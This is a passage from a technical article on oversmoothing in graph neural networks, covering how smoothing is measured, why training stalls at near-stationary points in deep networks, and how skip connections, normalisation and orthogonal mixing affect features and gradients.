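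Accuracy that stays stable as layers are added doesn't necessarily improve, and on many of the datasets shallow networks still performed best. But on Squirrel, Chameleon and ogbn-arxiv (a citation network of 169,343 papers), the best networks were relatively deep. Park and colleagues suggest that the best depth depends on the dataset, and that the field generalised too quickly from three small citation networks. Kipf and Welling were describing those three datasets when they originally remarked that two or three layers worked best. For most of the published models that Park and colleagues examined, researchers had searched for a good depth only below ten layers, so few would have noticed an exception.

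### When the features keep their size

The main reply to Park and colleagues is that nodes can still become alike relative to their size even if their values don't collapse to zero. In the averaging network in the table, multiplying both values by any nonzero number leaves the last column unchanged.

Roth attributes this to two properties when nodes have many features. The first, shared component amplification, is that a GCN layer amplifies the same patterns across the nodes most strongly in every feature, because the weights act on all patterns in the same way. The second, component dominance, is that the pattern with the largest eigenvalue outgrows the rest as layers repeat. Together they push the feature matrix towards low rank. Oversmoothing is the special case in which the dominant pattern is smooth, such as equal values or the degree pattern. Roth also gives a new proof of a 2023 theorem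 by Di Giovanni and colleagues. The theorem covers GCNs without activation functions that use the same symmetric weight matrix in every layer. In these networks, the energy of the rescaled features goes to zero from almost every starting point, however large the weights are.

*Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* extends this to weights that differ between layers. In a linear GCN with independent random weights, the part of the features outside the dominant pattern shrinks relative to the part along it, at a rate set by λ. This holds whether the features as a whole shrink or explode.

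The theorem needs one more condition than it states. A counterexample has two nodes with features (1, 1) and (1, −1), the averaging matrix from the table, and weight matrices that all multiply the first feature by 0.25 and the second by 2. Averaging preserves the first feature, which the nodes share, and halves the second. The first feature therefore shrinks to zero while the second stays at 1 and −1, so the difference between the nodes dominates even though the weights meet the stated conditions. Gaussian weights rule out such cases. The example also requires the second feature to have a mean of exactly zero, because any other mean would double in every layer and eventually dominate. But batch normalisation subtracts the mean in every layer, so a trained network could preserve such differences.

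Averaging also smooths Cora slowly. After 24 layers, the differences that decay most slowly still keep 92 per cent of their relative size. This is too slow to explain why GCNs fail on Cora at such depths, which gives some support to Park and colleagues.

Dividing by the size of the features solves only part of the measurement problem. In *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and More*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025) tested several graph networks on Cora with ordinary weights and with all weights doubled. The GCN's energy collapsed with ordinary weights and exploded with doubled weights, but the ratio of energy to the features' squared length stayed almost flat in both cases. They concluded that a GCN's features were "being rescaled, not necessarily oversmoothed". The ratio fell in attention networks and in GraphSAGE, another common graph model.

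Another explanation for the flat line is that their formula is the ordinary energy, which is zero for the equal values that attention produces but positive for a GCN's degree pattern. On the four-node graph, features that have completely converged to that pattern still have a ratio of about 0.04. A flat ratio is therefore compatible with full oversmoothing, and the theory predicts the difference between the GCN and the attention networks.

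### Smoothing without loss of accuracy

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica also question whether oversmoothing, where it occurs, is what lowers accuracy. A classifier needs to be able to separate nodes of different classes, but the nodes don't have to be far apart. If the nodes of each class move towards their own common point, a similarity measure can show a collapse even though classification becomes easier.

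Suppose a graph has two communities that match two classes, and each layer multiplies the difference between the communities by 0.95 and the differences within them by 0.5. After five layers, the difference between the classes is 77 per cent of its original size and the differences within them are 3 per cent of theirs, so the gap between the classes is about 25 times larger relative to their spread. After 100 layers, the gap is 0.6 per cent of its original size, but the spread within each class has practically disappeared. In exact arithmetic, a classifier with larger weights could still separate the classes perfectly. Learning those weights may be much harder, because the gap is now tiny compared with what all the nodes have in common.

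Measurements on trained networks also favour Park and colleagues' view that collapse to zero is the more damaging problem. Kelesis, Fotakis and Paliouras (2025), in *Analyzing the Effect of Embedding Norms and Singular Values to Oversmoothing*, recorded the average length of the feature vectors and the angles between the average vectors of different classes. Networks whose feature vectors had almost zero length could not learn. When the vectors were long enough and the model had enough capacity, networks reached competitive accuracy even with small angles. A measure that ignores length would therefore miss collapse to zero. Kelesis and colleagues deliberately use an absolute measure, the mean squared distance over all pairs of nodes, which is twice the square of the distance 𝓔 defined earlier.

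Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica also argue that preventing a collapse in energy does not necessarily restore accuracy. They cite an experiment by Rusch and colleagues in which adding biases to a GCN kept its energy from collapsing, but accuracy still fell with depth. This is weaker evidence against oversmoothing than it appears, because the features may have collapsed in a way that the energy did not measure.

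### Rank and accuracy

*Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* proposes using the rank of the feature matrix instead. The exact rank counts nonzero singular values and hardly ever reaches one, so the paper uses two continuous versions. The numerical rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The effective rank first divides the singular values by their sum to get proportions pₖ and is then

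exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ).

A feature matrix with singular values of 3 and 1 has a numerical rank of 1.11 and an effective rank of 1.75. Neither measure changes when all features shrink or grow by the same factor, and neither requires knowing the dominant pattern in advance.

To compare the measures, the researchers trained separate GCNs and attention networks at eight depths from 2 to 24 layers on seven datasets. They calculated the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of each measure, so a measure that falls as accuracy falls has a positive correlation. Ed-dib and Aboussalah later ran a similar test with 14 model configurations and 11 datasets, but they averaged the absolute correlations, so a measure can score well even if its correlation is positive on some datasets and negative on others.

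| Measure | Average correlation, 7 datasets | Average absolute correlation, 11 datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dirichlet energy | −0.72 | 0.63 |
| Dirichlet energy, normalised | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Distance to dominant pattern | −0.76 | 0.61 |
| Distance to dominant pattern, normalised | −0.45 | 0.67 |
| Mean Average Distance | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Numerical rank | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Effective rank | 0.91 | 0.69 |
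| Aggregation dispersion | – | 0.72 |

In the first test, the unnormalised energy was usually higher in the deeper, less accurate networks, the opposite of what a measure of oversmoothing should show. The effective rank followed accuracy closely, including in GCNs with biases, where its correlation was 0.98. Its lead was much smaller in the second test, which included two architectures with built-in protection against oversmoothing. All the measures did worse on those two. In the original study, too, the effective rank lost its positive correlation once the researchers added skip connections. With these connections, the 24-layer networks were as accurate as two-layer ones, so there was no drop in accuracy for it to track.

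A low rank does not prove oversmoothing. As in transformers, weights alone can lower the rank, and feature vectors on one line can still be far apart. In a 300-layer experiment on a ten-node graph, both rank measures fell to one whether random positive weights made the features shrink or explode. But a product of many random positive matrices approaches rank one even without averaging. The rank also fell when the weights were the identity matrix, which is better evidence because only averaging could mix the nodes. Running Park and colleagues' four versions with a measure that ignores feature size would test more directly how much averaging contributes.

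Aggregation dispersion, the measure that Ed-dib and Aboussalah proposed, depends only on the graph and the number of steps, so shrinking features cannot affect it and it requires no training. On ogbn-arxiv, computing it for all eight depths took about two minutes, while training a single network took more than nine. Its average correlation with accuracy was the highest of the eight measures, but its lead over the effective rank was not statistically significant.

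It was much less useful for detecting which networks had lost accuracy. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.60, while the number of layers alone scored 0.78 and the effective rank 0.81. Its low score is unsurprising because it gives the same value to every model with the same graph and depth. When the comparison was limited to networks with the same graph and depth, a variant that takes the architecture into account scored 0.75. The effective rank scored 0.85 in that comparison, so it carries information beyond depth. For choosing how many layers to use, none of the measures did better than always picking two layers.

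## Why training stalls once the last layer is trained

The convergence proofs for graph networks require sλ to be below 1, so large enough weights could keep the nodes apart. In *Graph Neural Networks Do Not Always Oversmooth*, Epping and colleagues found that infinitely wide GCNs about 100 layers deep match the original GCN's accuracy on Cora when the variance of their initial weights is just above a critical value. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) shows that suitable weights also exist for attention layers with skip connections and normalisation in which each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. For any set of linearly independent tokens, some choice of weights preserves every token's direction, although the choice may depend on the tokens.

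In *Revisiting Oversmoothing in Deep GCNs*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020) argued that training must find weights that undo smoothing, because the loss cannot fall while the nodes are indistinguishable. They trained a 32-layer GCN on Zachary's karate club, with labels for eight of the 34 nodes, and the nodes became more distinct over 500 rounds of training. But their argument holds only if training can lower the loss.

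In *Backward Oversmoothing* (ICML 2026), Keriven questioned that assumption by asking why plain deep graph networks usually don't learn large weights if large weights would help. Keriven's answer is that once the last layer has adjusted to its nearly identical inputs, the gradients of all the other layers are close to zero too.

### Two nodes with labels

In the two-node example from the first section, the nodes start at 1 and 0, and each layer halves the difference between them. Suppose the network has ten layers, with weight 1 in the nine hidden layers and weight a in the last. The labels are 2 and 0, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors.

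After ten rounds of averaging, the values are 0.5005 and 0.4995, so the two outputs are nearly equal for any moderate a. The last layer can at best match the average label.

| Last weight a | Outputs, approximately | Average error | Gradient of each hidden weight | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.501 | 1.249 |
| 1.5 | 0.75, 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.376 | 1.061 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 0 | −0.002 | 0.998 |
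| 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.497 | 1.247 |

At a = 2, the errors are close to −1 and 1. They are large but average to zero, and every hidden gradient is about −2 · 2^(−L), where L is the number of layers. Without averaging, the outputs would be a and 0, so a = 2 would fit both labels exactly.

The gradient is the same in every hidden layer, but for different reasons. In layer 1, the averaged features are still 0.75 and 0.25, but the error signals have shrunk to about −0.004 and 0.004 during backpropagation. In layer 9, the error signals are about −1 and 1, but the features differ by only 0.002, so the two nodes' contributions nearly cancel. In layer 5, both effects occur to a lesser degree.

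This example shows how the gradients disappear, but it doesn't show that training failed to reach a lower loss that was possible. With one feature and no activation function, the weights together only multiply the output by a single number, and no value of that number brings the loss below 0.998.

Two input features are enough for a better solution to exist. Suppose the first feature marks the first node and the second marks the second, so that X(0) is the identity matrix. If the hidden weights are also identity matrices and the last layer adds the two features, the outputs are exactly 1 and 1, the loss is 1, and each hidden layer's gradient has norm 0.002. If every hidden weight matrix is instead the inverse of P, with rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), each layer undoes its own averaging, and last-layer weights of 3 and −1 fit the labels exactly. These hidden matrices have norm 2, which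 is 1/λ for this graph. With identity hidden weights, however, the gradient is almost too small to move training towards this solution.

Yang and colleagues attributed their network's recovery to its activation functions and wrote that a linear version could not learn to undo smoothing. The two-feature example is an exception at any finite depth, because its weights can exactly cancel the averaging.

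### How error signals become alike

Park and Kim studied backward smoothing in linear networks. Keriven extended the theory to networks with activation functions and to averaging matrices that are row-stochastic but not symmetric, such as D⁻¹A.

An activation function complicates the backward pass because each error signal is multiplied by the derivative ρ′ at that node's own features. Two nodes with equal error signals but different features can therefore have different signals after this step. Theorem 2 bounds the remaining differences. The backward signal B(k) approaches a matrix whose columns are all multiples of π, the stationary distribution of P, and its distance from the nearest such matrix is at most

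(C/n) · A · [(sλ)^(L−k) + s^L λ^k].

C does not depend on depth, and A bounds the size of the output errors. A is constant for classification, but for regression it can grow like s^L because larger outputs can produce larger errors.

With s = 1, the two terms in brackets are λ^(L−k) and λ^k. λ^(L−k) is small far from the output, where the errors have been averaged many times, and λ^k is small far from the input, where the features have become alike and the activation derivatives differ little between nodes. Both terms are small only in the middle layers. For 100 layers and λ = 0.917, the bracket is about 0.42 at layers 10 and 90 but 0.03 at layer 50.

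In a linear network, the derivative is 1 everywhere, so the second term disappears and the bound is tightest at the first layer. With a nonlinear activation function, features that still differ in the early layers can make the error signals differ again.

The features' effect on the derivatives also makes the limit calculable. If ρ is smooth, nodes with nearly equal features have nearly equal derivatives. For tanh, features that differ by 0.01 have derivatives that differ by less than 0.008. Once the features are alike, ρ′ is therefore close to a single factor for each feature, the same at every node, and we can combine these factors with the weights:

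B(k) ≈ Pᵀ B(k+1) V(k).

V(k) is the transposed weight matrix W(k+1)ᵀ with its columns multiplied by the activation factors. The recursion is now linear in B. Since (Pᵀ)ᵐ tends to π1ₙᵀ, the signal well before the output is approximately

B(k) ≈ π · (1ₙᵀ B(L)) · V(L−1) ··· V(k).

The middle factor, 1ₙᵀB(L), sums the output errors over all nodes. Because Keriven defines the loss as a mean over nodes, this sum is the average error. Summing removes the differences between nodes' errors, which the network would need to tell the nodes apart.

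The forward limit in a nonlinear network has no comparably simple formula. The features still differ when they pass through the early activation functions, so the limit depends on those functions in a complicated way. The backward pass, by contrast, begins at the end of the network, where the features are already alike.

### From the last layer to every layer

Write F(k) = P X(k−1) for the averaged features that enter layer k. The gradient of its weights is F(k)ᵀB(k). Near the output, all rows of F(L) are close to some common vector vᵀ, so

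∂𝓛/∂W(L) = F(L)ᵀ B(L) ≈ v · (1ₙᵀ B(L)).

Suppose the last layer has trained until this gradient is nearly zero. In practice this happens quickly, because the last layer has no activation function after it and is easy to train. If v is not close to zero, the average error must then be close to zero.

The small average error then keeps the gradients of all the other layers small:

- In the last few layers, the features are alike, so each gradient is approximately a feature vector multiplied by the sum of the error signals. Multiplying by Pᵀ preserves this sum over nodes, and the activation factors hardly differ between nodes. The sum is therefore a linear function of the average output error, which is almost zero.
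- In the middle layers, the error signals have approached the pattern π multiplied by that same average. The signals themselves are therefore almost zero at every node.
- In the first layers, the activation derivatives may differ between nodes, but they cannot exceed 1. The weights can enlarge the signal by at most a factor of s per layer, so a small enough signal from the middle remains small.

By Keriven's Theorem 3, for any chosen δ, every layer's gradient is below δ if the network is deep enough and the last layer's gradient is small enough. Keriven calls weights that meet this bound a global δ-stationary point.

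For s = 1, the required depth is proportional to

2 log(1/δ) / log(1/λ).

Ignoring constants, δ = 0.01 requires about 13 layers when λ = 0.5 and about 106 when λ = 0.917. The factor of 2 arises because the forward and backward effects meet in the middle of the network. In the linear two-node example, the gradients shrink faster, as λ^L instead of λ^(L/2).

The theorem requires the features entering the last layer to stay above some minimum size, because if they collapsed to zero, the last layer's gradient would be zero whatever the average error was. A second version of the theorem drops this requirement and instead assumes random labels, with mean zero for regression or equally likely classes for classification. A constant output near zero then already has a small average error if the graph has enough nodes.

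### How much the weights can grow

The theorem allows the weights to stretch vectors somewhat, as long as s ≤ λ^(−α). The exponent α must be below about 0.38 for classification and 0.22 for regression. (The paper gives the second limit as 0.21, but its formula gives 0.219.) The limits on s for two values of λ are:

| Graph | λ | Limit, regression | Limit, classification | Forward threshold 1/λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
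| Two nodes | 0.5 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 2 |
| WikiCS | 0.917 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.09 |

The limits are stricter than the forward threshold because larger weights also enlarge any remaining differences in the error signals. Regression has the lower limit because its errors can grow with the outputs. If s lies between the relevant limit and 1/λ, the features still become alike, but the theorem does not guarantee small gradients everywhere.

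The limits also exclude the most common random weights, which have norms close to 2. The theorem best fits networks whose weights start close to the identity or another orthogonal matrix.

A corollary shows that such near-stationary points can have a high loss. For some regression problems, a deep enough network on enough nodes has a near-stationary point at which the loss is close to half the variance of the labels. A network that predicted the mean label for every node would have the same loss. (The corollary's statement omits the factor of one half, but its proof includes it.)

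Keriven also notes that the conditions hold for an open set of weights, so the weights remain in this flat region after small changes. The paper does not prove that the region contains an exact local minimum or saddle point. The corollary does not imply that other weights would achieve a lower loss on the same problem, although the two-feature example shows that they sometimes can.

### Near-stationary points and vanishing gradients

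*Position* quotes Keriven's summary that, once the last layer is trained, "gradients vanish at every layer". This differs from the usual vanishing-gradient problem, in which gradients shrink as they travel back, so early layers receive far smaller ones than late layers. Here the network is near a stationary point, so the gradient is small in every layer, including the last, and can become large again as soon as the average error changes. In the two-node table, moving a from 2 to 3 raises each hidden gradient from 0.002 to about 1.5 in absolute value, with the same ten rounds of averaging.

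Proposition 1 separates the two problems more formally, using an example with no activation function. Every node starts with the value 1, every weight is 1, and every label is 0. The loss is half the mean squared error. Every output is 1, so each node has an output error of 1/n. (The proof gives 2/n, but its final result requires 1/n.) The backward pass preserves the total error of 1, and every feature is 1, so the gradient is 1 in every layer at any depth, even though both the features and the error signals follow their smoothed patterns.

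The last layer in this example has not finished training. If its weight moves to 0, the outputs match the labels, so all gradients become zero. A near-stationary point is therefore a problem only if the loss is still high.

Park and colleagues had also disputed that oversmoothing causes vanishing gradients, because GCNs could still learn in their experiment with identical input features. The attention networks that failed in the same experiment are the extreme case of the mechanism in Theorem 3. All nodes have the same features within each layer of these networks, so each weight gradient depends only on the sum of the errors.

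### Why an ordinary network can avoid the stall

The last layer of an MLP also trains easily, but its other layers need not stop training. Keriven uses a linear MLP as a counterexample to show that Theorem 3 can fail without averaging.

In a two-feature version, the features are uncorrelated, have mean square 1, and add up to the label. An early layer passes on only the first feature, and every later layer multiplies it by 1. The last weight can change only how much of the first feature reaches the output, and 1 is already its best value, so its gradient is zero. The remaining error is the second feature. The layer that discarded it still has a gradient of norm 1, and a gradient descent step on that layer would begin to restore it.

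In a deep graph network, the second feature would be almost the same at every node at the output. Adding it would therefore change the average prediction but could hardly correct the error at individual nodes.

The proposition proves only that this mechanism does not affect every MLP. Deep MLPs may still often train poorly, because they have flat regions and poor local minima of their own.

### A hundred layers on WikiCS

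Keriven trained a 100-layer graph network with P = D⁻¹A and a 100-layer MLP on WikiCS, a network of linked Wikipedia articles about computer science. The initial weights were the identity plus a little random noise, which made s close to 1 and avoided ordinary vanishing gradients as far as possible. Keriven turned the class labels into integers and used regression because the stall was more pronounced with squared error. Every node had a label, and Keriven measured only the training loss.

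The graph network's gradients became very small within the first few iterations and stayed small, while its loss remained high. The MLP did not stall in the same way and reached a lower loss. Before training, the distance between features fell by a factor of about 0.90 per layer, close to λ, and the error signals were smoothest in the middle layers, as Theorem 2 predicts.

The paper repeated the comparison on five other graphs. The table gives λ and the factor λ^(L/2), which indicates how much smoothing occurs over half the network.

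| Graph | Layers | λ | λ^(L/2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic, dense | 40 | 0.742 | 0.003 |
| WikiCS | 100 | 0.917 | 0.01 |
| Synthetic, sparse | 100 | 0.923 | 0.02 |
| Cora | 100 | 0.971 | 0.23 |
| CiteSeer | 100 | 0.984 | 0.45 |
| PubMed | 100 | 0.986 | 0.49 |

The stall was much clearer on the first three graphs than on the three citation networks. This supports the proposed mechanism but makes it a less convincing explanation for failures on the citation networks that dominated early research. Oono and Suzuki's value for Cora, about 0.996, would imply even less smoothing, though they used the GCN matrix.

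The theorem guarantees little for a network like the one on WikiCS. For non-symmetric averaging, the constants in its proof include √n and the ratio of the largest to the smallest entry of π, which for D⁻¹A is the ratio of the largest to the smallest degree. With 10,000 nodes and a degree ratio of 100, these two factors alone multiply to 10,000. At λ = 0.917, canceling them would take about 210 layers, so the measured stall at 100 layers is stronger evidence than the bound.

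### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem requires an activation function whose derivative changes smoothly, but the experiments used leaky ReLU, whose derivative jumps at zero. With ordinary ReLU, two nearly identical nodes with features of 0.001 and −0.001 have derivatives of 1 and 0. If the nodes' common value is far from zero compared with the differences between them, their derivatives agree and the argument still works. The experiments suggest that this condition is often enough, but the theorem does not cover it.

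The theorem also assumes forward oversmoothing. On WikiCS, one averaging step can enlarge some differences more than ninefold, so the evidence that the nonlinear network's features converge there is only empirical.

The analysis uses the gradient from all nodes at once. Training on random subsets of labels would make the average error fluctuate, but this would not necessarily help. In the two-node example with a = 2, the first node alone gives each hidden weight a gradient of about −1, and the second alone gives about 1. Alternating between them pushes the weights back and forth with almost no net effect.

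A small gradient alone also does not determine how long training will take. Adam rescales small gradients, which may help some deep networks escape the stall. Yang and colleagues trained a 32-layer network that did learn to separate its nodes, though it used the GCN matrix, which is not row-stochastic, on a very small graph.

Epping and colleagues argue that training with both random noise and weight decay could also move a very wide GCN out of the oversmoothing regime and into the one where nodes stay distinct. In their argument, the balance between noise and decay sets the final variance of the weights, so the change could happen even with a near-zero loss gradient.

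The theorem also covers only plain networks, without skip connections or normalisation. In another experiment, Keriven added skip connections and set s to 5/L, which is 0.05 for 100 layers. This greatly reduced smoothing in both directions and appeared to avoid the near-stationary points, but the loss still tended to level off at a higher value than the MLPs' loss. Larger weights could make both the features and the error signals explode.

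## What lets gradients reach the first layers

In Keriven's last experiment, skip connections greatly reduced smoothing in both the forward and backward passes. They let part of the error signal travel back without being multiplied by the averaging matrix or the weights. How much this helps depends on the size of the branch, the update that a block computes and adds to its copied input. Branch size also affects how quickly items become alike, but a size that keeps gradients from vanishing does not necessarily keep items distinct.

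### Bounds from both sides

Suppose a block computes X + F(X), and let J be the Jacobian of the branch F. An error signal G at the block's output arrives at its input as G + JᵀG. If J has norm at most ε, the added term is at most ε times as long as G. The result is therefore at least 1 − ε and at most 1 + ε times as long as G. For L blocks and ε below 1,

(1 − ε)^L ‖G(L)‖ ≤ ‖G(0)‖ ≤ (1 + ε)^L ‖G(L)‖,

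where G(L) is the gradient at the output and G(0) the gradient at the input. Without skip connections there is no such lower bound, because a layer can erase a direction completely. For 100 blocks, the bounds are:

| ε | Smallest possible factor | Largest possible factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 (1/L) | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 0.02 (2/L) | 0.13 | 7.2 |
| 0.1 (1/√L) | 0.00003 | 14,000 |
| 0.5 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

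With ε = 1/L, the gradient keeps a usable size at any depth. With ε = 0.5, the bounds say almost nothing.

The earlier 1/√L scaling for transformers works well at initialisation, because random branches are as likely to oppose the copied signal as to reinforce it. Its poor figure of 14,000 in the table applies when all the branches push in the same direction. The 1/√L rule therefore relies on the branches being unrelated, which training can change, whereas the 1/L rule only needs branches of bounded strength.

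A healthy error signal does not guarantee a healthy weight gradient. If the branch is β·ρ(PXW), the gradient for the weights of block k is

∂𝓛/∂W(k) = β (P X(k−1))ᵀ (ρ′(H(k)) ⊙ G(k)).

The bounds apply only to G. The averaged features can still be close to zero, or so alike that positive and negative errors from different items cancel, as at Keriven's near-stationary points. The gradient of a branch's weights also contains the factor β, so weakening the branch shrinks that gradient, though Adam can largely compensate for a constant factor.

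### How much a skip connection slows smoothing

In the two-node example from the first section, averaging preserves the mean and halves the gap. Add a skip connection, give the branch strength β and set the weight to 1. Each layer then multiplies the mean by 1 + β and the gap by 1 + β/2, so after L layers the gap relative to the mean has changed by a factor of

((1 + β/2)/(1 + β))^L.

For β = 1, the relative gap is multiplied by 0.75^L over L layers, compared with 0.5^L without the skip connection. After ten layers, the gap itself has grown 58-fold, but the relative gap has shrunk to 6 per cent of its initial value. Although the nodes become nearly indistinguishable relative to their size, the gradient does not vanish, because its shared part grows 1,024-fold over the same ten layers.

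For β = 1/L, the factor tends to e^(−1/2), or about 0.61, so the total smoothing stays limited at any depth. However, a thousand such layers move information only about as far as one or two ordinary layers. The product of L such layers tends to the matrix exponential of P, a weighted sum of all the powers of P. About 37 per cent of the weight is on a node's own features, 37 per cent on one averaging step, 18 per cent on two, and 8 per cent on three or more.

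These figures assume that every weight is 1. *Residual Connections Provably Mitigate Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives long-run smoothing rates for random weights. It measures the share of the features' squared length that comes from deviations from the mean node, which stays the same when all features are scaled equally. The theorems assume no activation function, one fixed row-stochastic P, and weight matrices drawn independently from the same distribution. Without skip connections, the square root of this share shrinks in the long run by a factor of λ per layer for any weight distribution, apart from degenerate cases.

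With skip connections, the weight distribution matters. For Gaussian weights and a P with real eigenvalues, smoothing is always slower than without the skip connection. If the weights preserve squared length on average and each node has many features, their formula simplifies to a factor per layer of

√((1 + β²λ²)/(1 + β²)).

For the two nodes with β = 1, this is 0.79. For WikiCS, where λ is about 0.917, it is 0.96. After 100 layers, the differences that shrink most slowly would keep about 1.6 per cent of their relative size, compared with 0.02 per cent without skip connections. Skip connections therefore slow the loss considerably, but the nodes still become alike exponentially fast.

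Chen and colleagues also identified cases without exponential smoothing. In one, all weight matrices share the same eigenvectors, and their eigenvalues are bounded and equally likely to be positive or negative. In the two-node example, suppose the weight is randomly 1 or −1 and β = 0.5. Each layer multiplies the mean by 1.5 or 0.5, typically a factor of 0.87, and the gap by 1.25 or 0.75, typically 0.97. The gap shrinks more slowly than the mean, so there is no oversmoothing by this measure. But after 100 layers, the gap has typically shrunk to 4 per cent of its original size and the mean to less than a millionth. Chen and colleagues proved that the nodes stay distinct relative to the size of their features, but all the features can still shrink to zero.

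### Adding the initial features, and batch normalisation

GCNII uses a different kind of skip connection, which adds some of the network's initial features to every layer. Scholkemper, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Connections and Normalization Can Provably Prevent Oversmoothing in GNNs*, analysed this design for a symmetric P, without activation functions:

X(k) = (1 − α) P X(k−1) W₁(k) + α X(0) W₂(k).

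If the features do not follow a given pattern at the start, then with random Gaussian weights they provably stay at least some fixed distance from it, with high probability. In the two-node example with weights of 1, the gap settles at 2α/(1 + α) of its initial value. For α = 0.1 that is 18 per cent, and adding more layers does not shrink it further.

One of their propositions gives a probability that each layer's output keeps a component of at least a given size along the initial features. The printed probability cannot be right, because it rises as the required size increases. It is actually a bound on the probability that the component is smaller than that size.

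They also showed that, with suitable weights, this design can produce any combination of the initial features and their repeated averages, but nothing else. If all nodes start with the same features, the added term therefore provides nothing to distinguish them.

A skip connection from the initial features to every layer protects the features better than it protects the gradients of the early layers. It gives the error signal a direct path to the initial features and to any layer that computes them, but the signal for the first averaging layer's weights must still pass through every later layer. If the initial features have weight α, each of those layers multiplies the signal by at most 1 − α, provided the layer's weights do not amplify it. With α = 0.1 and 100 layers, at most 0.003 per cent remains. Adding the input again at every layer keeps the features distinct, but it also leaves the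 early averaging layers with little influence on the output.

Scholkemper and colleagues proved that batch normalisation keeps the features from collapsing to equal values or to the GCN's degree pattern. After the mean is subtracted, the values of each feature add up to zero, so they cannot match either pattern, whose entries are all positive.

The features still lose information. With k features per node, they converge exponentially, whatever the weights, to combinations of the k leading eigenvectors of the operator that averages and then subtracts the mean, and everything else about the initial features disappears. On a graph with unequal degrees, subtracting the mean also changes which patterns averaging preserves and weakens some that describe the graph's structure. Scholkemper and colleagues therefore proposed GraphNormv2, which learns what to subtract.

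They tested these methods on GCNs at a fixed depth of 20 layers and also with ordinary tuning. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | 20 layers, no normalisation | 20 layers, batch normalisation | 20 layers, GraphNormv2 | Ordinary tuning, batch normalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 46.0 | 84.0 | 84.8 | 85.2 |
| CiteSeer | 65.6 | 82.2 | 83.4 | 89.4 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 6.0 | 56.7 | 57.4 | 68.3 |

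Normalisation made the 20-layer networks trainable, but the extra depth did not improve accuracy on any of these datasets. Similarly, accuracy in Park and colleagues' 1,024-layer runs stayed stable on many datasets but did not rise.

### Large weights without a skip connection

*Graph Neural Networks Do Not Always Oversmooth* found that larger initial weights can keep node representations distinct even in a plain network. It also notes that the weight assumptions in the earlier proof for graph attention exclude these networks.

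This is consistent with the theorem that smoothing in a linear network proceeds at the rate λ for any weights. Without an activation function, large weights enlarge the mean and the gap equally. An activation function such as tanh, whose output cannot exceed 1, stops the mean from outgrowing the gap. Suppose the two nodes start at opposite values, δ and −δ, and the weight is 3. Each layer turns δ into tanh(1.5δ), and the nodes settle at about 0.86 and −0.86, where the gap is as large as it can be relative to the size of their values.

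But the gradient vanishes in this example, so distinct features don't guarantee usable gradients. Near 0.86, tanh is so flat that each layer multiplies the shared part of the error signal by 0.79 and the difference by 0.39. After 100 layers, less than a ten-billionth of the signal is left. In networks with large random weights, the usual problem is exploding gradients.

### Rotating instead of averaging

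Orthogonal matrices preserve the length of every vector, so an orthogonal mixing matrix would not shrink either features or error signals. Miglior, Gravina and Bacciu (2026), in *Stable Transformers for Graph Generation*, built one from attention scores. They subtract the transposed score matrix from the score matrix and scale the result, which gives a matrix K with Kᵀ = −K. They then use

R = (I − K/2)⁻¹ (I + K/2)

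in place of the softmax matrix. R is orthogonal for every such K. For two nodes, it rotates their pair of values. With 0.2 and −0.2 as the off-diagonal entries of K, it turns (1, 0) into (0.98, −0.20). Repeated rotation can even bring the two values together at some layer, but later layers separate them again, because a rotation loses no information.

They tested this in a model that generates graphs, comparing it with a standard graph transformer. The table gives the percentage of generated graphs that were valid, different from each other and absent from the training data. Planar graphs can be drawn without crossing edges, and block graphs consist of densely connected groups.

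| Layers | Planar, standard | Planar, orthogonal | Block, standard | Block, orthogonal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 95.5 | 90.0 | 89.7 | 95.0 |
| 16 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 84.9 | 95.0 |
| 32 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 92.5 |

Node features lost almost all their differences in the standard 32-layer model trained on planar graphs, but stayed distinct in the orthogonal model. When Miglior and colleagues added damping to the rotation, the quality of the graphs declined. This damping shrinks the node values without averaging them, so the test shows that shrinking signals are harmful but does not isolate the effect of smoothing. Their guarantee covers only the mixing step with the attention scores held fixed, not the feed-forward layers.

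The standard model had skip connections around attention, yet it failed at 32 layers. It normalised the features after adding the branch's output, and the position of that normalisation makes a large difference in transformers.

### Pre-Norm, Post-Norm and the strength of the branch

The original transformer of 2017 normalised each sum of input and branch, an arrangement that researchers call Post-Norm. Most current language models use Pre-Norm, which normalises only the input of the branch:

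Post-Norm: h ← Norm(h + βf(h)),

Pre-Norm: h ← h + βf(Norm(h)).

In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) studied how this choice affects the Jacobian of a whole stack of feed-forward blocks with random weights. Everett measured the Jacobian's effective rank divided by the number of features. A low value means only a few directions of the error signal reach the input with much strength. These blocks process each token separately, so the results don't involve averaging over tokens. In a network with a skip connection around every group of four blocks, the rank fell within each group and recovered at each skip connection.

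The important quantity is the ratio of the branch's Jacobian to that of the skip path. With L blocks, the full Jacobian is a sum over 2^L paths, each of which goes through some branches and skips the others. If each branch has ratio r, the paths through exactly k branches together have a typical size of about

(r√L)ᵏ/√(k!),

as long as k is much smaller than L. With β = 1/√L and ReLU, which halves the squared length, the sizes for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0.71, 0.35 and 0.14. Hardly any of the gradient passes through more than a few branches, and the rank stays high. With β = 1 in a 48-block Post-Norm network, the same reasoning puts the largest contribution at paths through about 16 branches. Each branch on a path reduces the rank a little more.

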